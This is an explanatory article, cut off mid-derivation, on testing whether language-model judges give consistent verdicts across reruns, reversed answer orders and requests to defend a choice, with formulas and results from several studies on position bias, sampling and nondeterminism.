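# Testing whether language models judge consistently: reruns, reversed option orders and defended choices

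## What is being tested when a model is asked to judge twice?

Developers use large language models to write answers and also to grade them. A model that grades is called a judge, and the practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge reads a question, one or more answers and instructions about what counts as good, then returns a score or a choice. That choice may change when the judge gets the same question again, when two answers swap places, or when someone asks it to defend what it picked. Researchers have developed tests for each of these situations.

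Judging takes a few standard forms. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie, and single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10. Either prompt can include a reference solution, which helps when the judge might get the mathematics wrong. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds lists of three or more candidates and sorts the possible outputs into scores, rankings and selections. Multiple choice is a kind of selection in which the model reads a question with lettered options and replies with a letter. The options can be answers from other models, translations or courses of action. The judge's verdict is the option it picks, identified by its content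 rather than its letter, because the same letter refers to a different option once the order changes.

Developers rely on these verdicts because human graders are slow and expensive, and open-ended questions rarely have an answer key that a simple program could check. An early argument for them came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with 58 human experts. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Those figures exclude ties and every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers were swapped. When these cases are included and counted as ties, GPT-4's agreement with the experts is 66% and the experts' agreement with one another is 63%.

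Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, lists flexibility, scale and the handling of open-ended tasks among the strengths of model-based graders. It lists non-determinism and the need for calibration against people among their weaknesses. Developers also use judges' preferences as labels when they train other models, as Li and colleagues describe. A single verdict can therefore move a model up a ranking or become a training example for the next model. Averaging over more questions reduces random noise in the verdicts, but it reduces a consistent bias towards the first option only if developers also balance the order of the options.

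### Temperature, sampling and the odds of a letter

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every possible next token it computes a number, the logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, which the developer sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

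Suppose a judge must reply with A or B, and at T = 1 the formula gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. Over many runs of the same prompt, about 70% of replies will be A, and two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At T = 0.5 the probability of A rises to about 0.84, and as T approaches zero the judge replies A almost every time, although the logits are the same in all three cases. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.51 at T = 1 would look just as steady at temperature zero as one that gives it 0.99, so steady replies are poor evidence of a strong preference.

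Some researchers work with the odds directly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), for example, treats the judge's output as a distribution over possible verdicts and measures how far the judgement moves, on average, between the two orders. The odds are harder to interpret when the judge writes an explanation before its letter, as the MT-Bench prompt requires. Two runs may then produce different explanations, each of which may make the letter that follows almost certain. The letter's probability in either run would then understate how much the verdict varies across runs.

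Testers can sometimes suppress the randomness. The model provider Cohere lets users set a seed, a number that makes repeated requests return the same text, but cautions that model updates may invalidate it. Other providers have removed such controls. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, so testers have to measure the effect of chance because they can't remove it.

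### Three ways of asking again

The simplest test is the rerun, in which the tester sends the same prompt to the same model a second time. Only the random sampling differs between the two runs. The rerun disagreement is the probability that two such runs give different verdicts.

In an order swap, the tester again keeps the question, the instructions and both answers word for word, but reverses the order of the answers. The probability that the verdict differs between the two orders is the swap disagreement. The swapped prompt is also a new run, with a new draw, so the verdict may change by chance. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) therefore tested 15 judges both ways, repeating identical prompts to measure what they call repetition stability and swapping the answers to measure position consistency.

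A request to defend a choice comes after the verdict, in the same conversation. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried one version of this test on fifteen models. The model first picks one of two responses. The experimenter then tells the model which response it preferred and asks what makes that response stronger. This remark is true in the control condition and false in the misattribution condition. The wording is otherwise the same, so asking again cannot by itself explain a difference between the conditions. Neither response changes, and the model gets no new evidence about their quality. A model that accepts the false remark shows choice blindness, the psychologists' term for failing to notice that somebody has replaced one's choice with the rejected option.

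### One comparison in both orders

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers to a user's question about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order. One answer covered dress and a few useful Japanese phrases, among other things, and the other covered forms of address and eye contact. Both times, GPT-4 chose the answer that came first and called it the more detailed one, although the standard prompt had told it not to let the order influence its decision.

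If the first answer shown is always labeled A and the second B, a judge that must choose one can give four pairs of letters across the two presentations.

| Reply to X-Y | Reply to Y-X | Verdicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | X, then X | The judge kept its verdict for X |
| B | A | Y, then Y | The judge kept its verdict for Y |
| A | A | X, then Y | The choice followed the first position |
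| B | B | Y, then X | The choice followed the second position |

When the option order is reversed, a judge that replies A both times has changed its verdict, because A now refers to the other answer; to keep its verdict, it has to switch from A to B. The etiquette case belongs in the third row. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a 2025 paper, runs every comparison in both orders and gives the same rule as a formula. J(X, Y) is +1 if the judge prefers the answer shown first and −1 if it prefers the answer shown second. The verdict is consistent when J(X, Y) = −J(Y, X).

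If the judge can also declare a tie, the two orders can produce nine pairs of verdicts instead of four. Shi and colleagues count two ties as consistent. If the judge declares a tie in only one order, they count the pair as a lean towards the first position when the answer shown first wins in the other order, and towards the second position when the answer shown second wins.

A single comparison cannot establish position bias, a systematic tendency to choose the option in a given position. A judge that tossed a fair coin at each presentation would land in each of the four rows a quarter of the time. It would appear to keep its verdict in half of all comparisons and to follow position in the other half, despite having no preference for either position. Position bias can be seen over many comparisons, when A-A occurs much more often than B-B or the reverse.

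### Where the swap test comes from

Psychologists knew long before language models that an item's position can affect whether people choose it. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, reports that the pairs drew 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, from left to right. When the researchers asked people to explain their choices, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

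Because the goods were identical, no difference in quality could explain the pattern, an advantage that later tests of judges rarely have. The direction of the effect is less certain. Nakajima and colleagues report mixed replications and cite supermarket research in California in which shoppers favoured the middle rows of a shelf. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima, right-hand users took 62% of items from the rightmost of four rows, and left-hand users took 63% from the leftmost.

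Language models also differ in which position they favour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, swapped the order of paired answers to 80 questions and found that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, answers from the model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT's own answers 2.5% of the time when they came first and 82.5% of the time when they came second. GPT-4's results conflicted more often when the models were closely matched. Swapping the order gave conflicting results on 37 of the 80 questions when it compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, but on only 4 when it compared Vicuna-13B with the weaker Alpaca-13B.

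The MT-Bench paper made swapping the answer order a standard check. To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn questions twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. The prompt normally calls the first answer "Assistant A", so a judge that seems to favor the first position may in fact favor the name. They therefore repeated the test with the two assistants renamed.

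| Judge | Assistants' names | Same result in both orders | Favoured first | Favoured second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |

The remaining few percent are replies in the wrong format. Renaming the assistants made little difference to GPT-4's judgments but a great deal to those of Claude-v1, whose apparent bias toward the first position was largely a bias toward the name "Assistant A". An ordinary swap cannot reveal this because it moves the answers but leaves the names in place.

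These numbers are old, and they came from a hard test in which the answers were so similar that people could not always tell them apart. The judges would probably be more consistent on pairs with a clear winner. When the two answers were identical word for word, the judges always called a tie, an option that the people comparing the stockings were not given.

This work led to the practice of calling the judge twice, once in each order, and awarding a win only to an answer that wins both times. Anything else counts as a tie. An alternative that takes fewer calls is to assign positions at random, so that order effects balance out over many comparisons. These effects persist in newer models, and researchers still report checks for them. *FiRE*, a 2026 paper on machine translation, reports position consistency for the models it uses as evaluators.

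### Who wrote it and who chose it

A judge can pass the swap test and still be unfair. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will pick it in both orders. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by putting three sample judgements in the prompt, but they cautioned that the gain might not mean better accuracy. In the terms of measurement theory, a swap test helps assess reliability (how far repeated measurements agree) but cannot establish validity (how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture).

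Self-preference and choice-supportive bias are easy to confuse, and both can persist when the option order is reversed. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself by more than the quality of the text warrants. A judge with choice-supportive bias favours an option because it chose that option earlier, whoever wrote it. A model that compares its own essay with another writer's for the first time can show self-preference but not choice-supportive bias, because it hasn't yet made a choice. If a model picks one of two essays by other writers and then rates that essay higher than it otherwise would have, it shows choice-supportive bias without self-preference.

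People confuse self-preference with choice-supportive bias because the two often favour the same answer. A model that picks its own essay and then argues for it might favour the essay because it wrote it or because it chose it. A second judgement can separate the two biases if the model first rejected its own essay for someone else's. Self-preference would make the model more likely to switch to its own essay, while choice-supportive bias would make it more likely to keep its first choice.

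In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found it hard to establish whether models favour their own answers when judging. Compared with human graders, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues declined to call this a bias because they had little data, the judges also favoured some other models' answers, and it was hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

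## How often does a verdict change when nothing else does?

Every test of a judge's consistency runs the judge again, so some of the verdicts that change after an order swap or a request for a defence would have changed anyway. Rerunning the judge with the same input measures how often this happens. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the share of verdicts that changed on a rerun ranged from about one in 800 to more than one in four, depending on the judge, its settings and how close the answers were in quality.

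### Why identical prompts give different verdicts

Random sampling can change the verdict at any temperature above zero, either directly or by altering the explanation that the judge writes first. Sampling is the best-established cause because testers can lower the temperature and see whether verdicts change less often.

At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time. Judges on commercial servers still change some of their verdicts. The usual explanation is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits. If it adds 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1001. A model's logits come from many such sums. Servers process requests from many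 customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied for first place, they can change which one the model writes, and every later token builds on that choice.

Batching may also matter because many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks. On a shared server, other customers' requests can affect which sub-networks process a given token. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware, which may round numbers differently.

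Researchers have documented these mechanisms for language models in general, but their role in changed verdicts is still a hypothesis. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, names all three as plausible sources but says the experiments measure only the effect, because an outside customer cannot see what happens on the servers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, doesn't isolate a cause either. Yorke cites *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, for the general point that temperature zero does not make a hosted model deterministic.

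The best evidence comes from judges that do not share a server. Kayla Schroeder and Zach Wood-Doughty ran open-weight judges on their own machines in 2024, according to Yorke, and found no variation at temperature zero but substantial variation above it. That fits the idea that shared servers cause the remaining changes, but it doesn't show whether batching, routing or hardware is responsible.

### From the judge's odds to the rate of disagreement

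Suppose a judge picks answer X with probability p and answer Y with probability 1 − p, and the runs are independent. Two runs disagree if the judge picks X and then Y, or Y and then X. Each of these sequences has probability p(1 − p), so:

rerun disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.7, this gives the 42% in the earlier example. The rate peaks at 50% when p = 0.5, so a judge whose verdict changes on half of all reruns has no preference between the two answers. If the judge can also declare a tie, the formula becomes one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the three verdicts, and the maximum rises to two thirds.

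Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the verdict steadier. With five runs, the more frequent verdict wins if it comes up three, four or five times. For p = 0.7:

- three times: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309
- four times: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- five times: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

If a model picks one of two options in 70% of independent runs, a majority vote of five runs will pick that option about 84% of the time. Two such votes would still disagree 27% of the time, compared with 42% for two single runs.

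| Probability of the more frequent verdict | Two runs disagree | Majority of five gives that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 99% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps least when the judge picks each answer about equally often. It also makes the judge's more common verdict even more common. If a judge picks the worse answer 70% of the time, a majority of five runs will pick it 84% of the time.

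Published rates are averages over many comparisons, so very different patterns can produce the same rate. A rate of 5% could mean that the judge is slightly inconsistent on every comparison, with p at about 0.974 for each. It could also mean that the judge is consistent on most comparisons and close to random on the rest. Ten reruns of each comparison are enough to tell these patterns apart.

### Ten reruns at temperature zero

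Ayyagari, who works at Google, asked how much variation remains after a developer takes the two standard precautions of fixing the judge's version and setting its temperature to zero. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all running on Google's cloud platform. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also among the ten models that supplied the answers. Ayyagari generated each answer once and stored it, so that only the judging could vary.

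On two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge chose between a model's answer and a fixed reference answer or declared a tie. With ten models, there were 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, the judge scored single answers from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari counted how often the order of two models changed from run to run, including changes into or out of a tie.

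Ten runs of a comparison form 45 pairs. The flip rate is the share of those pairs in which the verdicts differ, and it is an estimate of the rerun disagreement.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn | Arena-Hard, only comparisons that ever changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 39.8% |
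| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 37.8% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Gemini was therefore firm on most comparisons and close to undecided on a few, rather than slightly unsure about all of them. If it had a 97.4% chance of giving its usual verdict in each run on every comparison, about 23% of comparisons would show at least one change in ten runs, and nearly nine in ten of those would have only one run that differed. Of the comparisons where Gemini's verdict did change, only 26% had just one run that differed, and half split seven to three or closer.

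The rate of about 40%, which all four judges come near, depends on the number of reruns. If every non-unanimous split were equally common, the rate would be 40.7% with ten runs and 50% with five. The judges differ mainly in how often their verdicts change at all.

Haiku's flip rate was about a fortieth of Sonnet 4.5's, but differences between the models may explain only part of that gap. Ayyagari did not disable caching, so providers may have returned stored replies to repeated requests. If this happened more often with Haiku, the model would look steadier than it is. Because caching can hide flips, all the flip rates are lower bounds. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, and its rate might rise or fall with a larger one.

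Haiku changed its verdicts more often in a pilot with 80 Arena-Hard prompts, where it compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with answers from Flash-Lite, a lighter model in the same family. Its flip rate was 2.9%, more than twenty times its rate in the main study. The main study compared each model with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the better answer was probably often obvious. The pilot also extracted verdicts from free text instead of requiring a fixed format, which may explain part of the difference. Haiku's flip rate was nearly the same in both answer orders, at 2.86% and 2.89%.

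### What reruns do to a ranking

Gemini's changed verdicts barely affected how it ranked models on the two pairwise benchmarks. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in every rerun, and no model went from beating the reference answers overall to losing to them. Each model's score combines hundreds of verdicts, so changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. Only closely matched models changed places. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs.

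The other judges' rankings changed more. Between two runs on Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three changed at least 51% of the time. Even Haiku, the steadiest judge, had a different top five in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and a few changed verdicts could swap them.

Much of the ranking would be uncertain even with a perfectly repeatable judge, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible prompts. To simulate this uncertainty, Ayyagari repeatedly resampled the existing prompts. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate. The count was still six when Ayyagari removed run-to-run variation and left only the variation from sampling prompts. Across all judges and both pairwise benchmarks, run-to-run variation never added more than one pair. Rerunning the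 judge makes individual verdicts steadier, but separating two close models would mostly take more prompts.

### Turning the temperature down

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each at temperature one and ten times each at temperature zero. The average flip rate fell from 13.3% at temperature one to 2.8% at zero for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

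Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most frequent verdict, which is a different quantity from Ayyagari's. If a question splits 86 to 14, that share is 14%, but two runs will disagree 24% of the time. Yagubyan writes that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun, which understates how often verdicts change. Setting ties aside, the average rerun disagreement at temperature one must be between 14% and 24%, depending on how unevenly the minority verdicts are spread across the questions.

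Verdicts flipped much more often on some questions than on others. For half the questions, the flip rate was no more than 4% with GPT-4o-mini and 6% with GPT-4.1-mini, while for eight of the 29 it exceeded 20% with each judge. Coding, writing and reasoning questions produced the most changes, and knowledge and role-play questions the fewest. When the judges scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Many of the pairs they had to compare were close to tied.

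Randomness may not explain all of the flips. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so a judge that always picked the first answer would appear to split its verdicts about evenly. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still varied on seven questions, and on one of them its most common verdict came up in only five of ten runs. Yagubyan suggests rounding and batching as the likely reason, but an order effect could produce the same result.

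Taking the majority vote of repeated runs worked roughly as the binomial calculation predicts for a mix of easy and hard questions. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average. Three runs were enough to reach 90%, but reaching 95% took 11, because most of the remaining mismatches came from questions on which the judge was nearly undecided.

### Correcting agreement for chance

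So far the rates have counted raw disagreement, which is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if each run assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By convention, 0.8 counts as good.

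Suppose a judge labels 95% of summaries as accurate and 5% as inaccurate. Two runs that assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, so D_e is 0.095. If two real runs agree on 90% of the summaries, D_o is 0.10 and alpha is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If the judge used the two labels equally often, D_e would be 0.5, and the same 90% agreement would give an alpha of 0.8.

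Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each, with sampling switched on. On the SummaC benchmark, the judges labelled summaries as factually consistent or inconsistent with an article. On MT-Bench, they chose between two conversations or declared a tie. The accuracy figures in the table show how well the judges' SummaC labels match human labels, with equal weight given to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

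| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

No judge reached 0.8 on either benchmark. Qwen3-32B, the steadiest of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. When three runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so its rerun disagreement was at least 26%.

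Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling makes verdicts repeatable but less accurate. Their evidence for the loss of accuracy is weak, because accuracy without sampling was only 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, and single runs themselves varied by about that much or more. The gain from a majority vote was clearer, at 1.2 to 2.5 points. A judge without sampling gives the same verdict each time because it always follows one path, whereas a vote combines verdicts from several paths. On this benchmark, the vote came closer to the human labels.

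### When a fifth of the outcomes change and the total stays put

Yorke gave the judge a harder case by choosing two models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, whose published comparison was close to even. GPT-4.1, the judge, compared their answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. All the runs took place on one day in October 2026, with the temperature at zero and the version fixed.

The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders and each time gave one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke converted the verdicts into numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a win for o3-mini, and zero as a tie.

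GPT-4.1 mini received total scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100 in three identical runs. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between two runs, but the totals stayed close because the changes went both ways. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. When Yorke placed the three results in a larger ranking of 28 models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th, because several neighbouring models were within about two points of it.

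On a rerun, only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and they were concentrated among prompts where the judge had shown little preference. Yorke measured the strength of preference in a separate run, so the runs used to count changes could not influence it. Among prompts with an average verdict of zero, 43.4% changed outcome on a rerun, compared with 4.3% and 5.5% at the two strongest levels of preference.

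To tell whether new instructions alter a judge's verdicts, researchers need these reruns for comparison. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions. But rerunning the default setup changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning the accuracy-first setup changed 19.3%. Only the excess over the average of those two rates, 6.7 percentage points, is evidence that the new instructions made a difference.

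### Why the rates differ

| Study | Judge | Sampling | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | Four judges, two pairwise benchmarks | Temperature 0 | Pairs of runs with different verdicts | 0.13% to 9.71% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | Temperature 1 | Runs that depart from the most frequent verdict | 13.3%, 13.9% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | Temperature 0 | Runs that depart from the most frequent verdict | 2.8%, 7.9% |
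| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B on MT-Bench | On | Items without the same verdict in all three runs | 38.7% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, reasons first | Temperature 0 | Prompts that change outcome between two runs | 17.7% to 21.2% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, label only | Temperature 0 | Prompts that change outcome between two runs | 2.0% to 7.0% |

The rates differ partly because changes are counted differently. A verdict is more likely to change somewhere in three runs than between two, so the 38.7% for Qwen3-32B across three runs corresponds to somewhat more than a quarter between two. Yorke's outcomes combine two calls to the judge, one for each order, and a change in either call can change the outcome. If each call had a 10% chance of changing, at least one of the two would change 19% of the time. The cut-off between a win and a tie matters less. When Yorke counted the weakest preferences as ties,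 the default rate fell only from 21.2% to 19.3%.

The rate of changed verdicts probably depends a good deal on which answers are compared. Yorke and Yagubyan both selected closely matched answers, while Ayyagari compared ten models of varying strength with older reference answers. Most changes occur on close calls, so a benchmark with more close calls will produce a higher rate even with the same judge.

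Yorke suspects that the format of the reply may matter most. When the judge returned only a label, the rate dropped to between 2.0% and 7.0%, roughly the range Ayyagari found. This may be because small rounding differences have fewer chances to grow in a shorter reply. However, the label-only prompt under the default criteria also dropped several other instructions, and ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes. Ayyagari's judges wrote an explanation before their verdict and still stayed below 10% on the pairwise benchmarks, so writing first can't fully account for Yorke's higher rate. Yorke's default prompt does require more writing, though, because the judge has to answer the question itself before comparing the two answers.

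### Are repeatable judges right?

A judge that changes its verdict on a question with one correct answer must be wrong on some runs. If it splits seven to three, it is right at most 70% of the time. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would repeat its verdict on every run, even when that answer was wrong.

Two of Ayyagari's judges show the problem without any human labels. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite in all ten runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked Flash-Lite above Flash in all ten. Answer length may be part of the reason, since one of two corrections for length removed the conflict. In all, Ayyagari tested 15 rankings expected from the models' sizes, generations or public standing. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them.

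*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured how often two models repeated their scores and how closely those scores matched human ones. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, running locally, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. Llama gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama, the more repeatable judge, missed the human scores by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 for Qwen, and its scores were on average 23 points higher than the human ones. On mathematics, Llama's correlation with the human scores was close to zero, at 0.026.

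Disagreement among the people can't explain the gap, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. The experiment was narrow, since all the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and both judges were small too. Tiwari also does not state the judges' temperature. If it was zero, near-perfect repetition would be expected on a local machine, and is little evidence that the judges strongly favored their verdicts over the alternatives.

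*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models and three trained examiners grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The models judged at temperature zero. For three of them, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, the study includes determinism probes, which check whether a judge repeats its output when given the same input. These three models agreed with one another more than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.36.

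The examiners' disagreement came from a single question. The official grading rules do not settle how to score an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but leaves out the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the two lenient examiners' range, and none reproduced the third examiner's strict reading. The models agreed more closely than the examiners because nearly all of them took the same side on this point. Rerunning them would probably not have revealed the strict reading.

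## How can an order effect be told apart from chance?

Swapping the order of the options also means running the model again, so a verdict that changes after a swap may have changed by chance. Sometimes verdicts change so often that chance can't be the whole explanation. Otherwise, the tester also needs to rerun the model with the order unchanged.

### The most that chance can do

If position has no effect on a judge, the judge picks answer X with the same probability p in either order. Swapping the order is then equivalent to a rerun, so the swap disagreement is also 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. The average over many comparisons can't exceed 50% either, even if p varies between them.

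Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks the first position with probability q. If it picks the same position in both orders, it picks two different answers. It picks the first position twice with probability q² and the second position twice with probability (1 − q)², so its swap disagreement is:

q² + (1 − q)² = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)²

A square is never negative, so this rate is never below 50%.

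| Value of p or q | Position has no effect: 2p(1 − p) | Content has no effect: q² + (1 − q)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% |

The 50% limit applies if the tester counts only changes from one answer to the other. If the tester also counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a change, chance alone can produce a rate of up to two thirds.

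*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether judges favour models from their own family, applied both formulas to four open-weight judges. Gemma 2 chose different winners in the two orders on 78.8% of pairs, far more than would be expected by chance. Yi 1.5 did so on 53.4%, which is weaker evidence of an order effect. If the 1,164 pairs each judge saw were independent, a true rate of 50% would produce a result that high about 1% of the time, but they are not fully independent because six pairs share each prompt.

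If content had no effect on Gemma, a rate of 78.8% would mean that q is about 0.88. But Gemma might instead choose the first answer every time on 78.8% of pairs and judge the rest consistently by content. It would then pick the first answer in about 89% of all calls, so counting how often it picks each letter would hardly help to tell the two explanations apart. Reruns would help, because a judge that picks the first position with probability 0.88 disagrees with itself on 21% of them, while a judge of the second kind never does.

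If a judge changes its choice on fewer than 50% of pairs when the answers are swapped, we cannot tell from the swap alone whether position bias or chance is the cause. Qwen 2.5 changed its choice on 42.1% of pairs and Llama 3.1 on 47.3%. A judge with no position bias would reach 42% by chance if it had a 70% probability of choosing its preferred answer on every pair. A perfectly repeatable judge would also reach 42% if it always chose the first answer on 42% of pairs and kept its verdict on the rest.

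### A judge with a preference and a position bias

A more realistic model lets content and position both affect the choice. It uses the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability:

- P(choose X) = s(d + b) when X comes first
- P(choose X) = s(d − b) when X comes second

Here d is the content preference, positive if the judge favours X, and b is the position bias, positive if the judge favours the first position. Reversing the order changes the sign in front of b because X has moved to the other position, but d does not change because the answers are the same.

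Take d = 0.5 and b = 1.5, a mild preference for X and a stronger bias towards the first position. The judge picks X with probability s(2) ≈ 0.88 when X comes first and s(−1) ≈ 0.27 when X comes second. The verdict changes if the judge picks X in the first order and Y in the second, or the reverse:

0.88 × 0.73 + 0.12 × 0.27 ≈ 0.68

Two reruns disagree with probability 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.21 when X comes first and 2 × 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.39 when X comes second. The mean rerun disagreement is about 0.30.

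For a single comparison, the swap disagreement exceeds 50% only if the judge usually picks X in one order and Y in the other. In this model, that happens when the position bias is stronger than the content preference, so a judge can have a considerable position bias and still stay below 50%.

### Reruns are the control for the swap

Subtracting the mean rerun disagreement from the swap disagreement isolates the effect of order. The proof below is an original derivation, not a result from the cited studies. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks X when X comes first, and p₂ the probability that it picks X when X comes second. If all calls are independent, then:

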